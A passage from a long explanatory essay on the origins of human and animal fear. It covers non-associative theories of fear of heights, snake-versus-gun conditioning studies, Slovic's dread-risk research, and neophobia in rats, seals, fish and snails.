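Seligman's theory of preparedness requires at least one bad experience, even if only a mild one. Ross Menzies and J. C. Clarke proposed, and Poulton and Menzies later developed, a non-associative account in which some ancient fears require no bad experience. On this account, most children are afraid when they first meet the danger, and the fear fades as they meet it safely. It persists in people who have too little safe exposure or are slow to get used to things, and severe stress can bring it back.

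Some of the evidence comes from asking people how their fears began. Menzies and Clarke could trace the fear of heights to a bad experience in only 18% of 50 people, and in 11% of a larger group of patients. Earlier researchers had traced about two-thirds of phobias to bad experiences, but they had not checked whether people were already afraid beforehand, or whether anything unpleasant had happened apart from the fear itself.

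Chin (2008), in *The Reliability of Retrospective Methods for Exploring Onset of Height Fear*, discusses the objection that retrospective studies of height fear rely on memory. An adult who cannot remember a fright at the age of three may still have had one. The Dunedin study largely avoids this problem because parents reported falls within a few years of their happening. However, it did not count near misses, other people's frightened reactions or anything that happened after the age of nine.

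Poulton, Waldie and colleagues (2001), in *Failure to overcome 'innate' fear*, found some evidence linking fear of heights to fewer safe encounters with heights in childhood. But frightened children avoid climbing, so the fear could have caused the lack of exposure.

A more serious difficulty is that most of the fears appeared late. Of 94 people in the Dunedin study who feared heights at 18, 76 had said at 11 that they did not. In another analysis of the cohort, Poulton, Waldie and colleagues interpreted this pattern as the return of an earlier fear. But nobody had tested these people on a visual cliff as babies, so there is no record of an earlier fear. The interviewers also changed the question, from whether participants were afraid of heights to whether they had a "strong unreasonable fear" of them. If the theory allows a fear to persist, fade or return, it can explain almost any history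 unless researchers measure exposure and stress in advance.

The account also has to explain why babies who cannot crawl are calm above a drop. Poulton and Menzies (2002) accept that some fears appear only after certain experiences, and that fear of heights seems to need a brief period of moving around. They insist only that the experience need not be bad. This makes their account compatible with Campos's experiments, but it also means a fear they call innate may still depend on learning.

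### A built-in route to caution

Babies are bold at edges when they first start to crawl, and safe practice makes them more careful. Neither a hazard-specific prior nor a general one, in its simple form, predicts this. If babies were born with a high estimate of the danger of heights, they should stop at the first drop they reach. If they were wary of everything new, they should be most careful at first and less careful after weeks of crawling without harm.

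Experienced crawlers are cautious even in places they have never been. Only nine of the 51 babies in the 2008 slope experiment had ever gone down a playground slide by themselves, but the experienced crawlers still judged the slopes well. They had learned about their balance by crawling on safe floors, and could apply that knowledge to a new kind of danger without falling first.

Babies may therefore inherit a way of becoming cautious, such as a readiness to use visual motion for balance and to feel uneasy when it disappears. Because almost every baby gets the necessary practice by moving around, the caution can be nearly universal and look inborn. However, a baby that never moves by itself may not develop it.

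This difference between people and goats has a plausible evolutionary explanation. A goat can walk on its first day, so it may reach a cliff before it has had time to learn. A human baby spends months in other people's care before it can crawl. Its size and skill then change from week to week, so a fixed rule about how large a drop is dangerous would soon be wrong.

Caution that depends on practice can fail when a baby moves in a new way. Adolph and colleagues describe a 1980 experiment in which crawling babies refused to cross the deep side of the visual cliff. When the experimenters put the same babies in wheeled walkers moments later, the babies rolled straight over the edge.

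## Guns, sockets and nuclear power: responses to modern hazards

The babies who rolled over the edge in wheeled walkers are an example of evolutionary mismatch, a poor fit between an evolved response and an environment that has since changed. Crawling teaches babies about edges, but it doesn't prepare them for wheels. Mismatch can cause three kinds of failure:

1. People miss a new danger. Carbon monoxide from a faulty boiler has no colour or smell, so nothing warns those who breathe it.
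2. People take fright at an old danger that is now rare. In a Swedish survey that Mats Fredrikson and colleagues published in 1996, 5.6% of women and 1.2% of men had a phobia of spiders, although spiders in Sweden are practically harmless.
3. People notice a danger but respond in a way that no longer helps. Some faint at the sight of a needle because their blood pressure drops. This might once have slowed the bleeding from a wound, but it is no use in a clinic.

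The usual claim about modern hazards is that people don't fear them enough. This is true of carbon monoxide but harder to establish for guns, sockets and cars, which nearly everyone knows can kill.

### Snakebites and road deaths

Snakes are still a serious danger in much of the world. Coelho and colleagues cite estimates of up to 125,000 deaths a year from snakebite, plus 400,000 amputations and other severe injuries. Road crashes kill about ten times as many people, roughly 1.2 million a year according to the World Health Organization. Phobias do not follow these figures. In surveys covering 22 countries, about 7% of people had at some point had a specific phobia, such as a fear of an animal or heights, and these phobias were more common in richer countries, where snakes kill very few people.

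This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because psychiatrists diagnose a phobia only when the fear is out of proportion to the danger. A farmer terrified of the cobras in his rice field doesn't have a phobia, and neither does a pedestrian terrified of a lorry coming straight at her. Counting phobias therefore leaves out fears that are in proportion to real dangers.

The number of deaths also depends on how often people meet a hazard. Suppose each of the world's 8 billion people makes two journeys by road a day. That comes to nearly 6 trillion journeys a year, or about 5 million for every death. By Nesse's rule, giving up a journey to be safe would make sense only if death were more than 5 million times as bad as staying at home. Being calm about an ordinary car journey may therefore be sensible, even though cars kill far more people than snakes do.

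People fear car accidents even if they don't fear cars. In a survey, 660 people rated 60 short descriptions of threats, and modern threats such as electricity and car accidents provoked the most fear. A parked car is harmless, but a motionless snake may bite anyone who steps on it. Comparing fear of snakes with fear of cars therefore mixes up how old a danger is with how soon it could hurt someone.

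### Shocks from sockets and guns

Conditioning experiments offer a fairer test because researchers can pair old and new hazards with the same bad experience. In 1981 Hugdahl and Kärker showed three groups of volunteers pictures of electrical sockets, snakes and spiders, or geometric shapes. All three groups learned to respond to the picture that signalled a shock. After the shocks stopped, responses to snakes and spiders lasted longer than those to sockets or shapes.

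If people respond longest to whatever they associate with the punishment, they should have responded to sockets for at least as long as to snakes, because a socket is the obvious source of an electric shock. The result therefore favours an evolutionary explanation. But the volunteers had lived with sockets all their lives, and animals are slow to learn about a cue they have often met without consequences. This effect, called latent inhibition, could have weakened what people learned about sockets even if evolution played no part.

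Most people see real guns much less often. In 1986 Edwin Cook, Robert Hodes and Peter Lang compared responses to snakes, guns and household objects, using a loud noise instead of a shock. The noise should have suited guns better, but responses to snakes lasted longer than responses to guns. An evolved readiness to fear snakes should also have made responses to them last longer than responses to household objects. That difference was not significant, so the experiment failed to reproduce the basic effect.

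Heart rate sped up only in response to the animals. This difference appeared more reliably across Cook's six experiments than slow extinction did, according to the summary in PsychTable's *Wariness Around Snakes*, part of an online catalogue of possible evolved traits. It is some of the best evidence that learned fear of an ancient danger differs from other learned responses.

In 1989 Hugdahl and Johnsen showed volunteers snakes and guns that were either aimed straight at them or turned to the side, with one of the two directions signalling a shock or a loud noise. Conditioning was strongest for a snake facing the viewer when the punishment was a shock, and for a gun facing the viewer when it was a noise. Davey and others took this to mean that modern hazards can produce conditioning as strong as ancient ones do if the punishment suits the hazard.

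Öhman and Mineka disagree. They point out that people responded strongly to the pointed guns before any conditioning. Even when a gun turned to the side signalled the noise, people responded more to the gun aimed at them, which signalled nothing. They think the noise simply made people more nervous about a gun that already frightened them, an effect called selective sensitization. Öhman's group had to deal with the same effect in their early work on snakes.

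Their objection is good, but they also accept that guns might gain access to the fear module because films and newspapers so often link them with death. That makes the theory harder to test, since if culture can give guns this access, it might have done the same for snakes.

Öhman himself later helped to narrow the gap between responses to snakes and guns. *Skin conductance responses to masked conditioned stimuli*, which he published with two colleagues in 2007, tested whether learned responses to both survive when people cannot consciously recognise the pictures. As in Öhman's earlier work with Soares, they hid the pictures only after training. The learned responses to both survived only when the snakes and guns faced the viewer.

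Öhman's case for the fear module rested partly on learned responses to snake images that viewers didn't consciously recognise. Guns can evidently produce such responses too, so a response that occurs without conscious recognition isn't necessarily ancient. The response depended on whether the danger seemed to be approaching the viewer. Evolution may well have favoured sensitivity to approaching danger, but people must learn which end of a gun is dangerous.

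### Telling people that the shocks are over

In instructed extinction, the experimenter announces that there will be no more shocks. Learned fear of snakes and spiders survived this announcement in Hugdahl and Öhman's 1977 experiment, but Cook's group could not repeat the finding in 1986. In their experiments, responses to the animals faded as readily as responses to other stimuli.

Luck and colleagues revisited the question in 2020 in three experiments that included guns. The earlier evidence for resistance had come from comparing a group that saw fear-relevant pictures with a group that saw neutral ones. Groups can differ in other ways, such as how much they trust the experimenter, so Luck's team compared each person's responses to different kinds of picture.

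In their first experiment, learned fear of pointed guns did not resist the instruction. The second found inconclusive evidence that fear of snakes and spiders did. The third compared the two kinds of danger directly and found that fear of both fell after the instruction, with no difference between them.

Luck's team conclude that people learn from their society which things to fear, and that this explains the supposed effects of preparedness. The experiments don't establish this. They are strong evidence that conscious thought can affect fear of snakes, but people could have an evolved readiness to fear snakes and still calm down when someone they trust tells them the danger has passed.

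### Finding a gun in a picture

Modern hazards compare best with ancient ones in visual search experiments. In *The Detection of Fear-Relevant Stimuli*, Fox, Griggs and Mouchlianitis found that people detected guns as efficiently as snakes. Coelho's team cite another experiment in which a modern threat caught people's attention faster than an ancient one.

*Ecological Threats to Human Survival; An Evolutionary Perspective* (Shapouri, 2023) includes a systematic review, written with Leonard Martin, of studies comparing ancient and modern threats. Attention studies tended to find faster reactions to modern threats. People showed illusory correlations for both kinds of threat. The results of conditioning experiments were inconclusive. Nearly all the studies used dangerous animals as the ancient threats and guns as the modern ones, so the review provides little evidence about other hazards.

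Brain scans showed a clearer difference. Ancient threats tended to produce more activity in structures below the cortex, and modern ones more in the cortex. But this difference doesn't necessarily mean that people fear one kind of threat more than the other. Some of the areas that respond more to modern threats are involved in memory and in interpreting a scene, which people would need to recognise any danger they had learned about.

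One reason for the mixed results may be that a loose snake can strike at any moment, while a gun on a table needs someone to fire it. *Are natural threats superior threats?* tested this by varying whether someone was holding the animal or weapon in the picture. Snakes and spiders tended to have a bigger advantage in the search task than guns and knives when nobody was holding them, but the systematic differences disappeared when someone held the animals and wielded the weapons. This agrees with the experiment on hidden pictures, where direction mattered more than evolutionary age.

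Abado, Aue and Okon-Singer (2023) concluded in *Spider vs. guns* that attention and expectations may still work differently for ancient and modern threats, depending on the person and the picture's visual features. They also found that people who were more afraid of spiders tended to be less tolerant of uncertainty in general (a small to medium correlation), so their fear may not be entirely specific to spiders.

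### Heights, snakes, guns and masks

Comparing snakes with guns can't show whether ancient dangers have anything in common. Iveta Štolhoferová and colleagues therefore tested two ancient hazards and two modern ones in *Subjective and psychophysiological response to pictures of ancestral and modern threats*, published in *PLOS One* in March 2026. They analysed data from 119 people, most of them Czech or Slovak and about four-fifths women.

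Each person saw 28 pictures of one hazard, alternating with 28 pictures of leaves. There were no shocks, so the study tested people's existing responses, not how fast they learned. The snakes were all vipers in resting poses. The height pictures were views down from cliffs, buildings and bridges. Most of the gun pictures showed someone holding the weapon, and some of the guns pointed at the camera. The airborne disease pictures showed scenes from an epidemic, such as people sneezing, crowds in masks and patients in intensive care.

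The researchers measured the skin's electrical resistance, which falls when people sweat. Each picture appeared for five seconds, and the next came only after the person's skin resistance had settled. Afterwards, people rated how much fear each picture of the hazard caused, from 1 (none) to 7 (extremely high).

| Picture | Chance of a skin response | Average size of response (kiloohms) | Average fear rating |
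|---|---|---|---|
| Heights | 42.0% | 20.7 | 2.8 |
| Venomous snakes | 20.3% | 12.2 | 3.4 |
| Firearms | 18.8% | 11.2 | 3.2 |
| Airborne disease | 15.6% | 9.8 | 2.6 |
| Leaves | 12.2% | 9.8 | not rated |

All four hazards caused responses more often than leaves did. Heights caused responses about twice as often as snakes did, and the responses were larger. In both frequency and size, responses to heights differed significantly from responses to each of the other hazards, while those to snakes, guns and disease did not differ significantly from one another.

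Heights and snakes are both ancient dangers, but responses to them had less in common than responses to snakes and guns. This is the main reason Štolhoferová and colleagues reject a simple division between ancestral and modern threats. They suggest people judge heights by the details of the scene and their own experience of high places. The most frightening pictures of heights had an especially strong sense of depth. They also cite research showing that mice have a group of neurons that respond to high places but not to other frightening things. If people have similar neurons, fear of heights and fear of snakes may have separate evolutionary histories.

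Neuroscience News' *Evolution of Fear* (2026) reported that ancestral threats caused significantly more intense sweating than modern ones. This is true of heights but not of snakes. Snakes caused a significantly larger response than leaves did, and guns did not, but when the researchers compared snakes and guns directly, they found no significant difference.

The experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage for snakes, because only about 30 people saw each hazard and separate groups saw the snakes and the guns. Individuals also varied a great deal. The type of picture explained only about 6% of the variation in whether people responded, while picture type and individual differences together explained 33%.

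The leaves were also an imperfect comparison, because each appeared alone on a plain grey background, whereas the hazards appeared in full scenes. People might have sweated more at a photograph of a busy kitchen than at a leaf. This can't explain why heights stood out among the hazards, but it makes the small difference between responses to disease and to leaves hard to interpret.

Fear ratings predicted skin responses to guns, disease and heights, but not to snakes. Štolhoferová's team suggest that unconscious processing has more influence on responses to snakes. A simpler possibility is that the 28 vipers were too similar for a link to show. In an earlier experiment by the same group with a wider range of snakes, average fear and average skin response had a correlation of 0.77.

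Firearms are uncommon in the Czech Republic, so many of these people had probably never faced one. They still responded to guns about as often as to snakes, which suggests that people can learn a bodily response to a modern hazard from films, news and other people.

### Nuclear power and dread

Some modern hazards provoke strong public concern without causing any obvious bodily fear. The American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues began to study this in the 1970s by asking people to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Slovic summarised the results in *Perception of Risk* (1987). These are some of the ranks from two groups of the public and a group of professional risk assessors, where 1 is the riskiest:

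| Hazard | League of Women Voters | College students | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Handguns | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Electric power (not nuclear) | 18 | 19 | 9 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 7 |

Members of the public ranked cars and handguns near the top of their lists of risks, which we wouldn't expect if people were bad at recognising modern dangers. They ranked electricity and X-rays as less risky than the experts did, but nuclear power as far riskier. How recent the hazards are doesn't explain this pattern, because all five are modern. Nor does radiation, because it comes from both X-rays and nuclear power.

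The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each hazard caused in a year. The public's rankings did not, and mistaken estimates of deaths don't fully explain the difference. People ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item on the list even though they expected it to kill the fewest people in an average year.

To find out what else people had in mind, Slovic's group had them rate a longer list of 81 hazards on characteristics such as how new each one was and whether people exposed to it could control the risk. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds characteristics that tend to go together. Two main factors emerged:

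- **Dread risk** is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and fatal, and when the people who bear the risk are not the ones who benefit.
- **Unknown risk** is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe and poorly understood by science, and when its harm takes a long time to appear.

Nuclear power scored high on both dread and unknown risk. Car accidents scored low on unknown risk because they are familiar and their harm is immediate. Microwave ovens, which were still fairly new, seemed unfamiliar but not dreadful.

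Of the two factors, dread was much better at predicting how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have a general caution towards anything unfamiliar. If unfamiliarity were enough, microwave ovens should have caused much more alarm. Hazard-specific caution does not explain the pattern any better, because a power station looks nothing like a predator. People seem to respond to more abstract features of a danger, such as whether they can escape it and how many people it could kill at once.

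Slovic did not regard the public's view as a mere mistake. Someone who cares about rare catastrophes, or about who bears a risk, can reasonably rank nuclear power above a hazard that kills more people in an average year. Whether the public's concern is an example of mismatch therefore depends on whether annual deaths are the right measure of risk.

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that the factors explain most of the differences between hazards' average ratings, but only about a fifth of the variation in individual people's answers. Two people can agree that nuclear power is new and potentially catastrophic but disagree about how risky it is.

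Technological disasters may seem worse than natural ones partly because people can blame someone for them. Shapouri and colleagues compared ratings of pictures of natural and technological disasters from several standard collections. People found the technological disasters significantly more unpleasant, although slightly less arousing, even though natural disasters kill more people. Shapouri attributes this partly to the evolutionary age of the dangers. But other research finds that people judge the same harm more severely when humans caused it, and the ratings can't separate these explanations. The researchers also didn't measure how severe the pictured disasters were.

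### Fear, judgement and avoidance

These studies measure how people's bodies react to a hazard, how risky they judge it to be, and whether they avoid it. These measures can give different results. Štolhoferová's volunteers sweated most at heights but gave snakes the highest fear ratings. Slovic's volunteers ranked cars near the top of their lists of risks, but most Americans went on driving. Smokers often know that smoking is dangerous but have no fear of cigarettes.

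Avoiding one hazard can also expose people to another. After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads over the following year as a result. A plane crash has most of the features of a dreaded risk, because passengers can't control it and it kills many people at once. The travellers avoided the modern hazard they dreaded and accepted another that was more likely to kill them.

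Attitudes to a dreaded technology can also shift within a few years, without any change in human nature. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, the share of US adults who favoured building more nuclear power stations rose from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025. This doesn't necessarily mean that people came to think nuclear power much safer, because support depends on energy prices and worries about climate change as well as on perceived risk.

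Attitudes to artificial intelligence have moved the other way. Pew found that 50% of US adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life in 2025, up from 37% in 2021. Meanwhile, the share who had used the chatbot ChatGPT roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, to about a third. If the concern were only wariness of new things, it should have faded as people had more harmless encounters with the technology. However, the people who became more concerned may not have been the ones who used it most. People also learn about risks from the news, and a report of serious harm could outweigh many uneventful conversations with a chatbot.

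## Wariness of anything unfamiliar in animals

People learn about modern hazards from the news and from each other, so it is hard to tell how much of their caution is a reaction to novelty. Researchers can control what an animal has met before, or at least make a good guess. The best evidence for general caution therefore comes from rats, seals, fish and snails.

### Rats and new food

The brown rat is the classic example of neophobia. *Food Neophobia in Wild Rats (Rattus norvegicus) Inhabiting a Changeable Environment* (Modlinska and Stryjek, 2016) describes how a rat responds to an unfamiliar food. The rat stretches its neck towards the food, touches it with its whiskers and sniffs, then takes a small sample and moves away. It eats more over the following days only if the food does not make it ill.

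Rats have good reasons to eat like this. They can live on almost anything, so a new food is often worth having, but they can't tell in advance whether it is poisonous. Psychologists call this the omnivore's dilemma. Many other mammals can vomit if they eat something poisonous, but rats almost certainly can't. De Sousa, Nemoto and colleagues (2025), in *Emesis in Rodents*, reviewed a century of research and found a few reports of rodents retching but no proof that any rodent can vomit. In one experiment, researchers gave chemicals that make other mammals vomit to six rodent species, including rats, and none of the animals even retched.

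A rat that swallows a lethal dose of poison can't get rid of it. If it swallows a tenth of a lethal dose, it will probably recover and can avoid that food in future. Rats can learn to avoid a food even when the illness it causes starts as much as six hours after they eat it (*The Norway rat, from an obnoxious pest to a laboratory pet*).

These habits make rats hard to poison. *Impact of the Aversive Effects of Drugs on Their Use and Abuse* recounts that early poisoning campaigns struggled because rats rarely ate enough of the bait to die. The researcher Rzóska found that rats that had survived one poisoned bait refused it afterwards, but readily ate the same poison in a different food. Although the rats were initially cautious about new food in general, they had learned to avoid only the specific food that had contained the poison. If the illness had made them more suspicious of all new food,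 they should have refused the different food too.

Rats are also wary of new objects, although novelty alone may not be the reason. *Avoidance of New Objects by the Black Rat (Rattus rattus)* reports that wild rats took no longer to enter one arm of a maze when a new object replaced a familiar one there. They may respond more to a change in a familiar place than to the novelty of the object itself.

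Some wild rats are much less cautious than others. Modlinska and Stryjek studied about 50 rats on a farm near Warsaw, where the food and furniture kept changing and nobody had put down poison for four years. They placed 15 plain food pellets in one compartment of a box and 15 pellets coated with a spice, such as cocoa or curry, in the other. The rats often sniffed the spiced pellets and left without taking one. But they took all the spiced pellets on 23 of 25 days, and by the third day with each spice they took them as quickly as they had taken plain food. Modlinska and Stryjek conclude that the rats were briefly wary of an odd object but had no real fear of new food. However, the rats always carried the pellets away, so the cameras could not show whether they ate them cautiously.

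One theory is that rats became suspicious of new food because people kept trying to poison them. In support of this, rats that had lived apart from people for over a century on a New Zealand island showed no sign of food neophobia. Like other rats, they presumably couldn't vomit, so that inability can't fully explain why other rats are wary. Generations of poisoning may have favoured the most suspicious rats, or individual rats may become suspicious when they live in dangerous places.

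A familiar setting can also weaken the effect of an ancient danger signal. In *Wild Norway Rats Do Not Avoid Predator Scents When Collecting Food*, Stryjek, Mioduszewska and colleagues (2018) tested nine predator odours on a wild colony, and the rats kept collecting food beside them. A predator's scent without the predator may be a weak warning in a place that a rat visits every night.

### Turkeys and shapes overhead

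In the 1930s the biologists Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen moved cardboard shapes over the heads of young birds. One shape looked like a hawk when its short end was in front and like a goose when its long end was in front. Tinbergen reported that the hawk frightened the birds more, and the experiment became a textbook example of an inborn image of a predator.

The biologist Wolfgang Schleidt challenged this interpretation in 1961. He found that inexperienced turkeys were as alarmed by the goose as by the hawk, and that they gradually stopped reacting to whichever shape they saw often. Birds outdoors see many geese and few hawks, which could explain why they fear hawks more.

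Psychologists and biologists call this process selective habituation. It works as follows:

1. A young animal is alarmed by a broad class of things, such as anything that moves overhead.
2. Each time one of these things passes without harm, the animal's alarm at that thing weakens a little.
3. After enough harmless encounters, the animal ignores that thing but is still alarmed by the rest of the class.
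4. Predators are scarcer than harmless animals, so the animal rarely meets one often enough to get used to it.

The last step, Schleidt's rarity principle, has a weakness, because an animal could also get used to a predator it often saw without being attacked.

Young monkeys and tarsiers give alarm calls at many harmless animals, which Coelho and colleagues see as a sign of selective habituation. White-faced capuchin monkeys, for example, do not distinguish between species of snake until they are juveniles. But young animals could also learn such distinctions by watching their elders, so their calls do not show that habituation is responsible.

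### Killer whales that eat fish

Two kinds of killer whale live off the coast of British Columbia. Resident killer whales eat only fish and call to each other often. Transient killer whales hunt seals and other mammals, and are usually silent, probably because their prey can hear them. Groups of residents may spend several weeks in a small area when the salmon are running. A seal that dived at every call would lose a lot of feeding time, though ignoring all calls might get it killed.

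In the summers of 2000 and 2001, the biologist Volker Deecke ran experiments on wild harbour seals (Deecke 2003). He anchored a small boat about 100 metres from the reefs where the seals rested, and counted the seals at the surface every 20 seconds for at least two minutes. He then played a one-minute recording through an underwater speaker and counted for at least two minutes more. The recorded calls were about as loud as those of a whale several kilometres away.

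He first checked that the seals were reacting to the calls and not to the equipment. After transients' calls, the number of seals at the surface fell by an average of 49%. When he replaced the calls with background noise from the same recordings, it fell by 8%, which was not significant. The seals dived rather than swimming directly away, and many came up among kelp or in shallow water, where a killer whale would have trouble reaching them.

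In the main experiment, Deecke compared the calls of transients and local residents with those of fish-eating killer whales from Alaska. These whales live about 600 kilometres to the north, and nobody had recorded them in the seals' waters. They are close relatives of the local residents and would have been just as harmless.

| Calls | Prediction if seals fear only known seal-hunters | Prediction if seals fear all killer whales except familiar harmless ones | Average change in seals at the surface |
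|---|---|---|---|
| Transients | Dive | Dive | −44% |
| Local residents | Ignore | Ignore | −2% |
| Alaskan fish-eaters | Ignore | Dive | −47% |

The seals reacted as strongly to the calls of the unfamiliar, harmless Alaskan whales as to those of the whales that hunt them. A built-in list of dangerous calls would not explain this, because the calls of whales that don't hunt seals would not be on it. The seals must have treated unfamiliar calls as dangerous and learned that the local resident whales were an exception.

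The seals learned to recognize the calls of harmless resident killer whales, although the calls of dangerous transients would have been simpler to learn. The northern residents have 44 types of call and the southern residents have 26, and some northern families have no calls in common, whereas transients share several. But a seal can learn that a call is harmless just by hearing it often, while to learn that a call is dangerous, it may have to survive an attack or watch one.

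To see how this could work, suppose that a seal starts with the same Beta prior as the less confident of the two generally cautious agents described earlier, which relaxed after just over 40 safe encounters. If it hears residents 50 times a summer, it will start to ignore them before its first summer ends. If it hears transients five times a summer, it will need more than eight summers to relax, even if they never attack. If it survived a single attack, the number of safe encounters it needed would rise to more than 1,000.

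The experiment was small. Deecke used four recordings of transients, four of Alaskan whales and seven of local residents, and he treated each recording as a single observation. But the differences were large and very unlikely to have arisen by chance.

The origin of the seals' fear of unfamiliar killer whales is less certain. Deecke argues that the seals could not have learned it, because they had never met the Alaskan whales. This assumes that a learned fear does not spread to similar sounds. A seal that had survived an attack by transients might come to fear anything that sounded like a killer whale, and then lose its fear of the residents it heard every day. To rule out this explanation, an experimenter would need young seals that had never heard a killer whale.

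The experiment also did not test whether seals are wary of every unfamiliar sound. They may start with a fear of killer whales in general, which is a broad kind of hazard-specific caution. Deecke suggests playing them the sounds of harmless sea mammals such as humpback whales. If seals dived on hearing a humpback for the first time, their caution would be more general than a fear of killer whales.

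### Growing up around danger

Experiments with young fish and amphibians come closer to showing a fear of novelty itself. When a predator injures a fish, the damaged skin releases chemicals that alarm other fish of the same species. A fish that smells these chemicals has evidence that a predator is nearby but doesn't know what kind.

*Living in a risky world* describes an experiment in which Brown and colleagues exposed fish and amphibian larvae to these chemicals several times a day for four days. Afterwards, the animals feared any new smell, while animals of the same species that had lived in safer conditions did not. The new smells had never accompanied anything bad, so the exposure must have made the animals more cautious in general. In terms of the two hypotheses, it raised their prior probability that anything new would be harmful.

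A single frightening experience can sometimes have a similar effect. Rainbow darters, which are small fish, smelled the injury chemicals and a new odour together once. Two days later they feared both that odour and one they had never smelled. In other experiments, however, fish that had one such experience feared only odours from close relatives of the predator they had learned about.

Thapa, Salahinejad and colleagues (2024) found that living with signs of danger also had lasting effects on zebrafish (*Background predation risk induces anxiety-like behaviour and predator neophobia in zebrafish*). Tadpoles can be affected even before they hatch. In *Embryonic background risk promotes the survival of tadpoles facing surface predators*, tadpoles exposed to signs of danger as embryos survived better. Wariness of new things is especially useful to animals that don't recognise their predators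 at birth.

Evidence from the wild is harder to interpret. *Predation risk shapes among- and within-individual variation in behavior* compared 48 poison frog tadpoles from pools that contained predatory dragonfly larvae with 169 from pools that did not. Those from pools with predators moved less in a new environment and took longer to leave a shelter on their first trial. Living with predators may have made these tadpoles more cautious, or the dragonfly larvae may have eaten the bolder tadpoles before the tests.

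### Snails, crayfish and ash

Another way to look for general caution is to check whether the individuals most afraid of one danger are also most afraid of others. In *Fear generalization and behavioral responses to multiple dangers*, Sih, Chung and colleagues (2022) call this pattern fear generalization. They expect it to occur across dangers as different as predators, disease, moving vehicles and fire.

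In *Life as a fearful snail*, published in the *Journal of Animal Ecology* in 2026, Janice Yan, Richard Szeligowski and colleagues tested the idea on *Physa acuta*, a freshwater snail. They chose two very different dangers: crayfish, which eat the snails, and ash, which can wash into streams after wildfires.

Researchers collected snails from a stream near Davis, California, and reared young snails in three groups. One group grew up in water that always contained crayfish cues, another in water with ash, and the third in plain water. When the snails were adults, the researchers put each one in a plastic cup half full of water, with a little algae at the bottom. Once the hungry snail had gone down to feed, they added a drop of water containing either crayfish cues or dissolved ash.

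A frightened snail crawls to the surface, and a very frightened one climbs out and up the side of the cup. Leaving the water is risky because the snail can dry out. The researchers timed how long each snail took to reach the surface and recorded whether it left the water and how quickly. They tested every snail several times with each danger, which let them separate lasting differences between snails from chance variation.

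Some snails consistently fled faster than others from crayfish cues, and these were generally the same snails that consistently fled faster from ash. Growing up with a danger strengthened the snails' later response to that danger (sensitization) and also to a different one (cross-sensitization).

Cross-sensitization matters more for the question of general caution. If the snails had learned only about crayfish or only about ash, their experience of one should not have changed their response to the other. The result also resembles what happened to the fish. However, ash is an irritant and not merely an unfamiliar smell, so growing up in it might have harmed the snails and made them more sensitive to any chemical in the water.

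The link between individual snails' responses may have a simpler explanation. A snail that crawls fast or has a keen sense of smell will reach the surface sooner whatever is in the drop. The same species also responds similarly to predators and to atrazine, a weedkiller, but all these tests use chemicals in water. A test with a shadow or a vibration would better show whether each snail has one level of caution across different kinds of danger.

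Another theory, the risk allocation hypothesis, predicts that long exposure to danger should make animals less cautious, because an animal that is always in danger would starve if it kept hiding. Meuthen (2025) tested the hypothesis on the same species in *Risk allocation in a freshwater gastropod* and describes the evidence from invertebrates as mixed. Both theories could hold for snails if danger made them more cautious until hunger forced them to take risks.

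### Is anything entirely new?

In *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia*, Dorfman, Subach and Scharf (2026) argue that an animal never perceives anything as completely new. Its brain compares each new thing with past experiences and inherited fears, and the animal is afraid if the thing is similar enough to something frightening. On this view, an apparent fear of novelty is a collection of broad fears of particular things.

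On one account, an animal is born with a few broad fears, such as a fear of long, moving objects. Each fear covers everything that resembles one frightening thing. Safe experiences narrow these fears, and bad experiences add new ones, which are broader if the experience was severe or came early in life.

The model fits the seals well, since they could have a large mark for killer whales with a gap for local residents. It is less helpful for the fish that feared every new smell. If a bad experience can make an animal afraid of any smell, its fear no longer depends much on resemblance and is hard to distinguish from general caution.

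Inherited differences between animals raise a similar problem. Domesticated rats and birds are less afraid of new things than their wild relatives, even when researchers raise both in the same conditions. Dorfman and colleagues conclude that domestication has weakened inherited fears of particular things. But domestication could equally have weakened a separate inherited wariness of anything new. To find out, researchers could raise wild and domesticated animals without any bad experiences and test them with objects that resemble no ancestral danger.

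Animals that live in cities or at the edge of a spreading population are also usually less neophobic than others of their species. Bold animals may be more likely to succeed in these places, or the animals living there may have had fewer bad experiences. Dorfman and colleagues suggest raising the young of both groups in a laboratory to see whether the difference remains.

### Animals without predators

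Animals can lose their general caution when nothing hunts them for long enough. When Charles Darwin visited the Galápagos Islands in 1835, the birds were so tame that he pushed a hawk off a branch with the muzzle of his gun. In 2014 William Cooper and colleagues compared 66 species of lizard and found that those on islands let a person come closer before they fled. The farther an island was from the mainland, the closer the person could get.

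Marine iguanas in the Galápagos lived almost without predators for millions of years, until people brought cats and dogs to some of the islands. In 2007 Thomas Rödl and colleagues reported that chasing inexperienced iguanas did not raise their levels of corticosterone, a stress hormone. After a few such experiences, their corticosterone did rise, and they began to flee sooner. But to escape a dog or cat, they would have had to start fleeing at about ten times the distance at which they fled from people.

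Biologists use the term "naive prey" for animals that fail to recognise an introduced predator. People accidentally brought the brown tree snake to the Pacific island of Guam in the 1940s, and it wiped out most of the island's native forest birds. The birds' failure to recognise the snake may be only part of the reason, because it hunts at night and eats eggs and chicks. Some naive prey learn quickly if they survive. In Canada, pond snails from a lake without invasive crayfish learned to recognise the crayfish after a brief exposure.

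Nimmo (2021) suggests that animals could be naive about fire as well. Those from places that seldom burn may not react to the smell or sound of a fire, which would put them at greater risk as fires spread to new areas.

The iguanas were not frightened of the first dog they saw, so animals are not always wary of unfamiliar things. Caution uses time and energy, so natural selection tends to remove it where there is little to fear. An animal's wariness of a new danger therefore depends on how dangerous its own life and its ancestors' lives have been, and may have little to do with how dangerous the new danger is.

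### Fears that outlast the danger

Some hazard-specific fears persist long after the hazard has gone. Richard Coss and colleagues studied ground squirrels in California, which approach snakes cautiously, wave their tails and kick sand at them. Coss estimated that some populations had lived without dangerous snakes for as long as 300,000 years, but these squirrels still recognised snakes. Arctic ground squirrels, whose ancestors had lived without snakes for about three million years, dealt with them much less effectively.

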